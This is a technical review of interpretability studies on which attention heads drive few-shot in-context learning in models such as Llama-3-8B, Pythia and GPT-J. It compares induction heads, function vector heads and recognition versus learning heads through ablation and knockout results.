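Removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B lowers ten-shot accuracy on SST-2 from 94.6% to 92.5% with natural labels and from 94.0% to 70.7% with arbitrary ones. The second drop is about eleven times as large, although the reviews are of the same kind and the intact model does almost equally well in both cases. Removing random heads lowers accuracy by one point. The comparison between natural and arbitrary labels is perhaps the most persuasive in the study, because it suggests that the damaged model can still tell good reviews from bad ones but has trouble connecting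 them to labels whose use it must learn from the prompt.

ETHOS shows a similar contrast. With natural labels, the removal costs 0.4 points, and with arbitrary labels it costs 18.9. Here are the ten-shot accuracies with arbitrary labels, in percent:

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction removed | 1% random removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 94.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ETHOS | 70.3 | 51.4 | 62.3 |
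| Llama-3-8B, SUBJ | 69.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, SST-2 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, RTE | 80.1 | 61.7 | 77.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, BoolQ | 80.7 | 70.1 | 79.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, ETHOS | 82.5 | 68.3 | 76.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, SUBJ | 64.9 | 51.3 | 62.6 |

Even when intact, Llama-3-8B could learn arbitrary labels on only three tasks, so removing heads could not impair this ability on the others. On those three, removing 3% of its heads did little further harm, and Crosbie and Shutova infer that the heads responsible are among those with the very highest scores.

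InternLM2-20B on SST-2 is an important exception. Like Llama-3-8B, it has to learn the arbitrary labels from the prompt, yet removing the top 1% of its induction heads lowers accuracy by less than a point, and removing the top 3% (69 heads) lowers it by less than two. Either the heads that learn this mapping are not among those 69, or enough of the remaining heads can learn it too.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) reached a similar conclusion about labels using more models. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, they removed 50 induction heads from open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, or about 5% of the heads in Llama-3-8B. In one task, the prompt assigned objects to the categories sport, plant and animal, and the model had to classify another object. Removing the heads did little harm when the prompt used the ordinary category names. When it used arbitrary symbols instead,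 removing the induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. The researchers suggest that the model can answer the ordinary version from memorised facts, but needs both those facts and the induction heads to answer the version with symbols.

Song and colleagues also tested GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with ten worked solutions in the prompt. Llama-2-70B solved 59% of the problems when intact, 1% with 250 induction heads removed, and 50% with 250 random heads removed. Llama-3-70B went from 89% to 51%, and random removal left it at 87%. However, removing the top 50 or 100 heads from Llama-3-70B, about 1% or 2% of its total, had no appreciable effect on accuracy. It is also unclear how much the GSM8K results reflect learning from examples. The model solves each problem in several steps, reusing numbers from the question and from its own earlier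 steps. Removing heads that copy could disrupt this even if the model made no use of the worked solutions, and Song and colleagues offer the reuse of intermediate results as a possible explanation for the results.

### Blocking the pattern and leaving the head

Removing a head takes away everything it does, so Crosbie and Shutova used attention knockout to test whether the induction pattern was what mattered.

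Crosbie and Shutova first looked at where the five highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B attend on the fruit and furniture task. At the final colon, where the model has to answer, the top-scoring head attended mostly to the example labels, especially the correct one. At the token "ape" (the end of "grape"), it attended to words that had come after other fruits. Both patterns look like induction that matches categories instead of exact tokens. They appeared in several heads but not consistently, and the attention to labels was clearest in later layers.

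They then blocked this pattern. Take a prompt like this one:

```
grape shark: Foo
couch soldier: Bar
fig panda:
```

The experimenters go through the prompt and do the following in each chosen head:

1. At each token, they find the earlier tokens of the same category. At "fig", the earlier fruit is "grape". At the last colon, they are the two earlier colons.
2. They find the tokens that came directly after those. After "grape" came "shark", and after the two colons came "Foo" and "Bar".
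3. They forbid the head to attend from the current token to those tokens. The head can't look from "fig" to "shark", or from the last colon to "Foo" or "Bar".
4. They let the head attend to everything else as usual, and measure accuracy again.

For the letter tasks there are no word categories, so they applied the block only at labels, line breaks and colons.

In Llama-3-8B, the block does nearly as much harm as removal when 1% of heads are affected. Ten-shot accuracy on Repetition falls from 91.3% in the intact model to 65.3% after the block and 59.7% after removal. On Recursion, accuracy is 68.7% after the block and 67.9% after removal. With 3% of heads affected, the gap widens on the binary word tasks. Accuracy on the fruit and furniture task, for example, is 82.2% after the block and 69.4% after removal, so some of those heads probably contribute in other ways.

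In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in 3% of heads reduces accuracy on Repetition more than removing those heads does (to 61.2% rather than 72.5%). Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend heavily on their pattern. But a blocked head may also mislead the model. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the labels and 30% to other tokens. After the block, the softmax scales the 30% up to 100%, and the head adds a full-strength vector that contains information only from those other tokens. A removed head adds an average vector instead, which may be easier for later layers to ignore.

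The knockout is good evidence that these heads matter because of where they attend, but weaker evidence that they matter because they match the query with the examples. At the last colon, the block hides all the labels, right and wrong, so a head that read every label equally without matching would also lose its input. Crosbie and Shutova report no knockout on random heads, so it is unclear how much harm the same block would do to those heads. They tried it only on the letter and word patterns and note that the result still needs to be checked on language tasks.

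Since all the colons are the same token, earlier heads presumably have to write information about the preceding text into the colon's vector before a later head can find the right label. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this kind of division of labour, from an experiment on artificial sequences with hidden rules about which token follows which. Zeroing the heads that carried information about the preceding context lowered the model's accuracy and made its induction heads attend to the wrong places more often. Zeroing equal numbers of other heads did much less harm.

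### Other routes from the examples to the answer

Crosbie and Shutova say that they did not test whether induction heads are the *only* mechanism behind few-shot learning, and that removing one part of a model cannot in principle settle this. A different kind of knockout suggests that other mechanisms also contribute. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3-8B on six sentence-classification datasets, including SST-2, with four examples per prompt. They stopped every head in the model from attending from the last token of the query, where the model answers, to the labels of the examples.

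If the model learned only by looking up labels from that position, the block should have reduced accuracy to the zero-shot level. The intact model scored 68.6% with examples and 50.7% without. After the block, it scored 58.3% with examples, so it lost a little over half of the benefit they provided. Blocking an equal number of random connections lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

Cho and colleagues regard the lookup as part of the dominant mechanism and suggest several ways the model could bypass it. For example, the model also predicts an answer at the colon before each example's label, using the examples before it. The query's last token could pick up these earlier predictions without attending to any label. When they cut the connections between these positions, accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so this route appears to exist but is probably minor on its own.

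They also found, mainly in Llama-3-70B, that more than half of the heads that attend strongly from the query to the labels did not favour the correct ones. This matters for interpreting Crosbie and Shutova's knockout, because it means a head can attend to labels in a few-shot prompt without selecting the right one. Overall, the results support the view that looking up labels is important for few-shot accuracy, but in ordinary classification tasks much of the benefit remains without direct access to the labels.

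### Which answers the damaged model gets wrong

In a follow-up, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) repeated the pattern tests on Llama-3.1-8B and reported results separately for patterned and random sequences. They ranked heads as Crosbie and Shutova had, and removed them by setting their attention weights to zero. They measured recall, the share of queries of each kind that the model labelled correctly. Because the letter tasks had equal numbers of the two kinds, accuracy is the average of the two recalls.

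With ten examples on Repetition, removing the top 1% of induction heads lowers recall by 44.4 points on random sequences but only 2.5 on patterned ones, so accuracy falls by about 23 points. Removing the top 3% instead lowers recall on patterned sequences by 76.7 points and raises it on random ones by 14.5, so accuracy falls by about 31 points. Removing 3% of heads at random lowers accuracy by about four points.

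These drops are somewhat smaller than those in Llama-3-8B, but they confirm the main finding in a closely related model. The two recalls help explain the drops, since they suggest that the model answers "Foo" too often with ten heads removed and "Bar" too often with 31 removed. In both cases, it is much worse at telling the two kinds of sequence apart, and which label it overuses may not matter much.

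Doan and colleagues interpret the results differently because they concentrate on patterned sequences. They describe the effect of removing 1% of heads as modest and that of removing 3% as a collapse of pattern recognition, but most of the accuracy loss on Repetition already occurs at 1%. In one passage they also attribute the collapse to three heads, but their tables give nearly the same figures for 3% of heads, or 31. They also noticed that removing more heads led to broken outputs. Some of the errors may therefore come from general damage, particularly since they took whatever token the model produced next as its answer, whereas Crosbie and Shutova compared only the permitted labels.

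The study was mainly about "repetition neurons", units in the MLP layers that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. To find them, Doan and colleagues compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after a repetition began. Switching off 250 such neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered ten-shot recall on patterned sequences by 38 to 68 points, depending on the task. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads as well brought the drop to more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

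Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect the pattern and the late neurons then act on it. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test the order of events, and two independent mechanisms could produce the same combined loss. Recall on patterned sequences also overstates the effect on accuracy. A model that answered "Bar" to everything would lose all its recall on patterned sequences and still have 50% accuracy. The only ordinary few-shot classification task in the study was SST-2, and Doan and colleagues did not remove induction heads in that test. They switched off the late neurons, which lowered the F1 score with five examples from 0.889 to 0.857. F1 combines recall with the share of positive answers that are right.

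## The case that function vector heads carry few-shot accuracy

Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by how they attend to repeated random tokens. Todd and colleagues had earlier looked for heads whose output could make a model do a task when the prompt contained no useful examples. They found that very few heads were enough, and that some of them were also induction heads.

### How many heads a function vector needs

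GPT-J has 448 attention heads. Todd and colleagues ranked them by their average effect over 18 tasks, all of which GPT-J does better with ten examples than it would by always giving the most common answer. They then built function vectors from increasing numbers of top-ranked heads and added each vector to prompts without examples. For most tasks, accuracy levelled off at about ten heads, though a few tasks kept improving with more. For larger models, the team kept roughly the same proportion:

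| Model | Heads in the model | Heads in the function vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

The choice of about 2% comes from a test on GPT-J, but it also worked well in other models. In Llama 2 70B, adding function vectors to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on the six main tasks from 8.2% to 83.8%.

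At the last token of a few-shot prompt, the ten function vector heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the examples' answers. An induction head would also attend there if it matched the last colon with the earlier ones. But only three of the ten score high for induction, so the others presumably locate the answers in some other way.

The function vectors these heads produce evidently contain more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues converted each vector directly into next-token probabilities. The country-capital vector favoured "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", all of which are capitals. The researchers then built a substitute vector that gave the same probabilities to the function vector's top 100 tokens, and tested both on prompts without examples. On country-capital, the substitute reached 58.1% accuracy and the original 83.2%. On antonyms, the substitute reached only 4.8% and the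 original 48.2%. A substitute that matched the probabilities of the whole vocabulary reached 39.6% on antonyms but only 29.0% on country-capital.

Antonyms also rule out a simple account in which the function vector is a fixed step from one word's vector to another's. If adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", adding $v$ again would have to lead back to "big":

$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \qquad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}}$$

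Together these give $2v = 0$, so the step would be zero. Adding function vectors in the last layers also has almost no effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a computation that later layers carry out.

These results show the effect of adding the output of FV heads to a model that lacks good examples. They do not show that a model with good examples depends on those heads, since it could have other ways of working out the task. Testing whether it does requires removing the heads.

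### Testing both groups in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt ran this test and also removed induction heads from the same models for comparison. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 7B. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models openly, along with checkpoints from their training.

Yin and Steinhardt took 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues and split them at random, using 26 to compute FV scores and keeping 11 for testing. The test tasks include sorting news stories by topic, translating English words into German, naming the instrument a musician plays and picking the first of five words. Yin and Steinhardt added eight more test tasks, for a total of 19. Four of the added tasks are variations on the old ones, such as translating from French into English or capitalising the second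 letter of a word. The other four are "binding" tasks, which require the model to track which attribute belongs to which thing.

Even with this split, a scoring task and a test task can be similar. English to French and English to Spanish were both scoring tasks, so a head that helps with translation could score highly on them and then matter for English to German. The results are therefore best read as applying to tasks of this kind, mostly short questions with answers of a word or two.

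For each model, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top 1% to 20% of heads in either the induction ranking or the FV ranking. They compared the resulting accuracy with that of the intact model and that of the model with random heads removed. They used mean ablation, but the overall finding was the same when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another head chosen at random.

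### How far the two groups overlap

Before removing any heads, Yin and Steinhardt checked whether induction heads and function vector (FV) heads were distinct groups. They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by FV score. In seven of the twelve models, the two lists had no heads in common, and in the other five they shared 5% to 15%.

In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has 20, so an overlap of 5% to 15% means only one to three shared heads. Two unrelated lists would share 0.4 heads on average. The absence of overlap in the smallest models is not very informative, because 2% of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M is a single head.

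The two scores are also related in a way that the overlap doesn't show. In most of the models, the top FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads are about as high for FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank of roughly 50th to 100th, so a top FV head can miss the top 20 for induction score and still score far higher than a typical head.

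Yin and Steinhardt also report that induction heads tend to sit in early-middle layers and FV heads slightly deeper, and take this as further evidence that the groups are distinct. This evidence is weak because the difference in depth is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05) in only three models (the smallest GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M). It is not significant in any model with a billion parameters or more, with p-values of 0.68 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.83 in Llama 2 7B, although the removal experiments separate the two groups most clearly in larger models.

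### Removing the heads without exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top-ranked induction heads and the top-ranked function vector (FV) heads in separate tests, without excluding heads that ranked high on both lists. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and this gap was wider in larger models.

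The effect of removing induction heads approached that of removing FV heads as more heads were removed. The FV heads' induction percentiles suggest that this happened because the larger removals included more FV heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, for example, the top 10% of induction heads is 102 heads. If the strongest FV heads mostly rank between 50th and 100th for induction, many of them will be among those 102, but few will be among the 20 or so heads in the top 2%.

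The overall overlap between the removed sets doesn't measure this problem well. At 20% removal, the two sets share very roughly 20% to 30% of their heads in the models with 1,024 heads, and unrelated rankings would share 20% by chance. But the shared heads probably include most of the strongest FV heads, and losing those may matter more than losing a much larger number of lower-ranked heads.

### Removing the heads with exclusion

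To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment using what they call ablation with exclusion. They removed induction heads except those in the top 2% by FV score, and removed FV heads except those in the top 2% by induction score.

Suppose researchers want to remove the 5% of heads in Pythia 6.9B with the highest induction scores, or 51 heads, without removing any of the 20 heads with the highest function vector (FV) scores. They go down the induction ranking and skip any head in that top 20. If they skip four, they continue to 55th place to reach 51. They still remove the same number of heads, but the strongest FV heads stay intact.

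With this change, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still did heavy damage, even though the strongest induction heads remained. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the earlier harm from removing induction heads came mostly from heads that rank high on both scores, and that a model can do few-shot tasks reasonably well as long as it keeps its top 2% of FV heads.

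Yin and Steinhardt plot the accuracies but don't tabulate them, so the values here are approximate readings from the plots. Averaged over the 19 tasks, the intact Pythia 6.9B answers about half of the queries correctly, and the most damaging removal lowers this to around 20% or less. The intact Llama 2 7B scores a little over 60%. Its accuracy falls to around 20% or lower in the worst case without exclusion, but stays above 30% in every case with exclusion.

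Exclusion protects induction heads as well as FV heads, which matters for interpreting the difference in Llama 2 7B. If removing FV heads is the worst case in both experiments, as the general pattern suggests, then keeping the 20 strongest induction heads preserves some accuracy in a model that has lost most of its FV heads. Induction heads would then contribute something to these tasks, even if removing them barely lowers accuracy while the FV heads are intact.

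The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Pythia 6.9B never gets above 30% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test where guessing would give 20%. It does no better at capitalising the second letter of a word. Removing heads can't lower accuracy much on tasks the model already does poorly, so the average drop probably understates the damage on tasks it does well.

Yin and Steinhardt also repeated Todd and colleagues' test of adding a function vector to a model given prompts with shuffled answers. They built the vector from the top 2% of FV heads in each model and used a vector built from random heads as a control. In most of the twelve models, the function vector restored most of the accuracy that the model has with correct examples. Pythia 2.8B was the exception. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that its heads may be too small, with 80 dimensions each compared with 128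 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B.

Together, the two kinds of experiment make a strong case that FV heads matter for these tasks. Adding the heads' output provides much of the benefit of good examples, and removing the heads takes much of that benefit away. For induction heads, Crosbie and Shutova have evidence only from removal, though their knockout experiment adds some information about how the heads work.

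The FV score varies between studies. Yin and Steinhardt found no head in Llama 2 7B with a score above 0.02, less than half the 0.047 that Todd and colleagues found in the same model. The difference most likely comes from the choice of tasks. Todd and colleagues scored heads only on tasks that the model could do and whose answers were not in the prompt, while Yin and Steinhardt averaged over a broader set. A different selection of tasks could change which heads make the top 2%, as well as their scores.

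The implications for earlier studies are less clear. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that those studies may have credited induction heads with effects that came from FV-like behaviour in some of the same heads. This could apply to Crosbie and Shutova, who did not compute FV scores and so could not have spared the FV heads. But none of Yin and Steinhardt's 19 test tasks resembles Crosbie and Shutova's letter patterns, and their twelve models did not include the two that Crosbie and Shutova used, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Exclusion may also not be a fair control, since the heads it spares may be doing induction too. Yin and Steinhardt give most weight to a different explanation, the use of token-loss difference in older work, but that can't explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy.

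Yin and Steinhardt posted the work as a preprint in February 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They slightly reworded the abstract for the conference, describing few-shot learning as "driven primarily by FV heads" rather than depending primarily on them, but the findings it reports are the same.

### How the heads develop during training

The two groups' scores are closely related, which is odd if the groups are distinct. To find out why, Yin and Steinhardt measured both scores at eight checkpoints during each Pythia model's 143,000 training steps.

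Induction heads appeared around step 1,000. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined a little. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores rose slowly until the end of training. These steps are approximate because there were only eight checkpoints, but the order was the same in all seven models.

Many heads that ended training with high FV scores started as induction heads. For example, one head in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B reached an induction score of about 0.4 early in training, comparable to that of heads that remained induction heads. Its induction score then declined while its FV score climbed to about 0.02. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads with high FV scores that later became induction heads. The heads with the highest induction scores at the end of training had low FV scores throughout.

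High FV scores hardly exist before step 16,000, so a head had little opportunity to start as an FV head and later turn into an induction head. This makes the one-way pattern less surprising. It is more informative that so many FV heads had high induction scores earlier, since they could have developed from heads of any kind.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, and kept improving gradually until the end of training. This does not fit well with the idea that FV heads account for nearly all few-shot accuracy, because accuracy was already rising thousands of steps before strong FV heads existed. Something else must have produced the early gains. Induction heads are an obvious candidate, and Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge this possibility, but much else in a model also changes at that stage of training.

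### Two conjectures about the link

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for how these heads develop, and they prefer the conjecture that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, a model first learns the simple induction mechanism, which helps somewhat with few-shot tasks, and some of the induction heads later turn into FV heads because the FV mechanism works better.

Several observations fit the idea that induction heads develop into FV heads during training. Individual heads appear to make this change, and never the reverse. FV heads emerge later in training, as one would expect of a more complex mechanism. Removing induction heads with low FV scores does little harm to a fully trained model, which makes sense if better heads have replaced them. However, some FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint, so a head doesn't have to be an induction head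 first to become an FV head.

An alternative conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this view, a head continues to perform induction but gains another function, so its attention spreads over more kinds of tokens. Its induction score then falls because the score measures how much of its attention follows the induction pattern. For example, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to induction matches early in training might drop to 0.3 once it divides its attention between two functions, even though it still performs induction whenever that is useful.

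The combination view, that FV heads matter because they mix induction with something else, easily explains why induction scores and FV scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that, if this were true, FV heads that do little induction should matter less, yet removing FV heads seriously reduces few-shot accuracy even when the top induction heads are kept.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because exclusion spares only the top 2% of heads by induction score, and the typical function vector (FV) head is at the 90th percentile or higher on that score. Many of the FV heads removed with exclusion could therefore still do a fair amount of induction. A better test would remove only FV heads with average or below-average induction scores. Both conjectures predict the falling induction scores, so those don't help decide between them either.

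Yin and Steinhardt propose testing the stepping-stone idea more directly by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still develop.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to running that test. They trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same data and settings as Pythia. One used the ordinary training loss, while the other's loss excluded every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair of tokens. If a text contained "vintage cars" twice, for example, the second "cars" did not count, so the model gained nothing by learning to copy it. The excluded tokens made up 31.7% of the training tokens. The researchers call the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

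At the end of training, the Hapax model copied repeated random tokens with 66% lower accuracy than the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues report that 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one in the Hapax model. Six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the token to be copied.

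The team then tested both models with five examples on 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce the answer from its own knowledge. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the Hapax model. In some of these tasks, the right answer to the query can appear among the examples' answers, where a model could copy it. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never shared the query's answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model scored 22.1%. The Hapax model still developed FV heads and depended on them for abstractive tasks.

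This counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone conjecture, in which a model must form many powerful induction heads before it can develop FV heads. A weaker version remains possible, in which a head needs only a modest tendency to attend to what followed similar tokens in order to develop into an FV head. The Hapax model still had some induction attention, which its heads acquired gradually over about 1,800 steps, and it could have learned that much for other reasons.

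The accuracies are also low, as expected from small models trained for only 19,900 steps. If FV heads in this kind of model first become noticeable at around step 16,000, as they did in Yin and Steinhardt's measurements, the experiment covers only the beginning of their development. It does not show whether the ordinary model's stronger induction heads would have given it an advantage later in training.

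## The view that induction heads supply the set of possible answers

A model with attention heads removed can mislabel a film review in two ways. It may answer "negative" instead of "positive", or it may answer with a word that isn't a label. Both mistakes lower accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) counted them separately. They concluded that induction heads mostly help a model recognise which answers are possible, and that a different group of heads helps it choose among them.

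Yang and colleagues call the first ability task recognition and the second task learning, a distinction Jane Pan and colleagues proposed in 2023 after experiments with altered labels. In a sentiment task, recognition means knowing that the answer must be "positive" or "negative", and learning means working out from the examples which of the two fits a given review. If the conclusion about induction heads is right, removing them could greatly reduce accuracy even though they contribute little to the choice between labels.

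### Scoring heads by the direction of their output

A language model has a direction for every token in its vocabulary, and it gives the highest probabilities to the tokens whose directions best match its final vector. The directions for the labels "positive" and "negative" define a plane, and those for three labels define a three-dimensional space. Yang and colleagues take a head's output at the last token of the prompt and measure the part that lies in the space that the labels define.

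The length of the shadow is the head's recognition score. The learning score measures how closely the shadow points from the wrong label towards the right one, whatever its length. For two labels, the scores are

$$R = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad L = \frac{a \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $a$ is the head's output, $Pa$ is its shadow on the plane, and the two $u$ vectors are the directions of the labels. With more than two labels, $L$ averages over the wrong ones.

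The table below applies the formulas to four made-up outputs of three numbers each. The first number pushes the model towards "positive", the second towards "negative", and the third affects only other words. The right answer is "positive".

| Head's output | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (0.3, −0.3, 4) | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| (3, −3, 1) | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| (−3, −3, 1) | 4.24 | 0 |

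The head in the first row raises both labels equally, so it can help only with recognition. The head in the second row mostly affects other words, but its small output in the plane favours the right label.

The outputs in the last two rows, (3, −3, 1) and (−3, −3, 1), get the same recognition score as (3, 3, 1), even though the first strongly favours the right label over the wrong one and the second makes both labels *less* likely. A high recognition score therefore means only that a head strongly affects the labels, and such a head may also help to choose between them.

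### Removing the top 3% of heads

The seven datasets cover sentiment (SST-2 and MR), subjectivity (SUBJ), question type (TREC) and whether one text follows from another (SNLI, RTE and CB). Each prompt had eight examples with ordinary label words, and the model could answer with any token. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues ranked the heads using 50 queries and removed the top 3%. They report accuracy and the share of answers that are valid labels, whether or not they are correct. Accuracy cannot exceed this share.

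Removing the recognition heads from Llama-3-8B cut the share of valid answers, meaning answers that were one of the task's labels, from nearly 100% to about 20%, averaged over the datasets. Accuracy also fell drastically. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid answers by only about 10%, which is roughly what one would expect if the model still answered with labels but chose among them at random more often. Removing the top 3% of induction heads had much the same effect as removing the recognition heads, and most of the lost accuracy came from answers that were not labels.

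Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, the largest model they tested. In Llama-3-8B, they also varied the share of recognition or learning heads removed, from 1% to 10%, and the contrast between the two groups held throughout.

They then changed the prompts in two ways. In one test, they scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI", and kept the labels. Such examples show which labels are possible but not when to use each one. Removing the learning heads barely changed accuracy, while removing the recognition heads still lowered it sharply. In the other test, they kept the texts and replaced the labels with digits, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". Removing the recognition heads had little effect, while removing the learning heads lowered accuracy about as much as before.

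Adding the heads' output to prompts without examples gave similar results, at least for classification. In Llama-3-8B, the recognition heads' output raised accuracy to about the level the model reaches with examples, and the learning heads' output helped less. The two kinds of output worked about equally well in the Qwen models, which already had higher accuracy without examples. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, the learning heads' output helped more in most models. Recognition probably matters so much in the main results partly because every task there has a short, fixed list of answers.

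Attention heads may not be the only components that represent the set of possible answers. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) describes an experiment on OPT-1.3B, a smaller model in the same family as OPT-66B, with prompts that paired names with foods or sports. Copying the activity of late MLP layers from a food prompt into a sport prompt shifted the model's predictions towards foods in every trial. Copying the whole vector at one late layer, to change which sport the model gave for a name, worked in only 62% of cases. This supports the distinction between the kind of answer and the particular answer. Heads may still have a role in recognition, because the late MLP layers could have received the information from them.

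### Which heads count as induction heads

Yang and colleagues give the model few-shot prompts and add up each head's attention from the final colon to the labels of the examples, instead of using the induction score from repeated random tokens. A head that matches the final colon with the earlier colons will score high on this measure, but so will a head that attends to the labels for any other reason. The measure counts attention to right and wrong labels equally.

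Under this definition, a link between induction heads and recognition is not very surprising, because a head that attends to all the labels and copies them will write in the label plane without favouring the right answer. The top 10% of heads on this measure rank, on average, at around the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning, which is the average expected of heads unrelated to learning.

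Even so, most of the top induction heads are not top recognition heads. In Llama-3-8B, the top 3% of recognition heads are at layer 26 on average, while the top induction heads and the top learning heads both average about layer 17. It is therefore unclear why removing heads in the middle of the model should destroy recognition. These heads may collect the labels, which the later recognition heads then pass on to the output. Neither score would detect this, since both measure only what a head adds directly to the labels' scores. One could test this explanation by removing the induction heads and checking whether the recognition heads still write in the label plane.

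### Heads that copy wrong labels

Some heads that read labels do more than supply the set of possible answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts in which every example had a wrong label, assigned consistently. For example, all the sports might be labelled "animal" and all the animals "plant". With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly gave the wrong answer that the examples implied, so it was following them rather than guessing.

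To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues measured how much attention each head pays, from the query, to the labels of examples in the query's own class. They then subtracted its total attention to the other labels divided by the number of other classes. With three classes, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to labels from the query's class and 0.2 to the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over the labels of the three classes scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0. Yang and colleagues' measure would rank the second head higher because it counts all attention to labels (0.9 against 0.8).

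Halawi and colleagues chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, using a toy task in which the model sorts objects into categories. They set these heads' outputs to zero and tested the model on 14 other datasets. On average, this closed 38.9% of the gap between accuracy with correct examples and accuracy with wrong ones, or about 11 points if the gap is 28. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with wrong examples. Removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy with correct examples by only 1.3 points.

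They call these heads *false induction heads*. On the toy task, the heads raised the wrong label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's, while for random heads the difference was close to zero. The heads are probably not the whole mechanism, since more than half of the gap remained without them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports that two other groups of heads, including previous-token heads, help process false examples.

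Yang and colleagues say their account explains false induction heads, among other findings, since a head that only supplies the possible labels need not support the right one. But the heads that Halawi and colleagues removed favour the label that the prompt attaches to inputs like the query, which is task learning from misleading examples. When the examples are correct, the same behaviour should favour the right answer. The model can often give that answer without examples, which may be why removing the heads did so little harm in that case.

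Cho and colleagues give a fuller account of how both kinds of head could coexist, in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. They divide few-shot classification into three steps:

1. The model gathers the meaning of each text at the colon that follows it.
2. Heads copy this information from the colon into the vector of the label.
3. At the query's colon, other heads search for labels whose texts resemble the query and copy those labels.

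Most heads that attend to the labels do not single out the right ones. Cho and colleagues say this biases the model towards the most common label in the prompt. These heads could supply the set of possible answers, while the minority that do single out the right labels help to choose from it. Some of that minority do so on several datasets and others only on particular ones.

The second step mattered less than one might expect. In Llama-3-8B, stopping labels from attending to the colons before them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, about a third of the loss from hiding the labels from the query. If labels help only because heads can match the text information stored with them, the two losses should be similar. However, this block still allowed a label to collect information directly from the words of its example.

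### Near-chance accuracy among the permitted labels

Crosbie and Shutova's results pose a problem for the view that induction heads only supply the possible answers, because their scoring method compares only the permitted labels. Suppose a model gives "Foo" a probability of 0.60 and "Bar" 0.30, and removing some heads lowers these to 0.006 and 0.003. Another word is now the most probable, so Yang and colleagues would count the answer as invalid, while Crosbie and Shutova would still count it as "Foo". If removing the heads only stopped a model from recognizing the permitted labels, its accuracy under Crosbie and Shutova's method should have fallen little. Yet accuracy on the letter patterns fell nearly to chance in Llama-3-8B.

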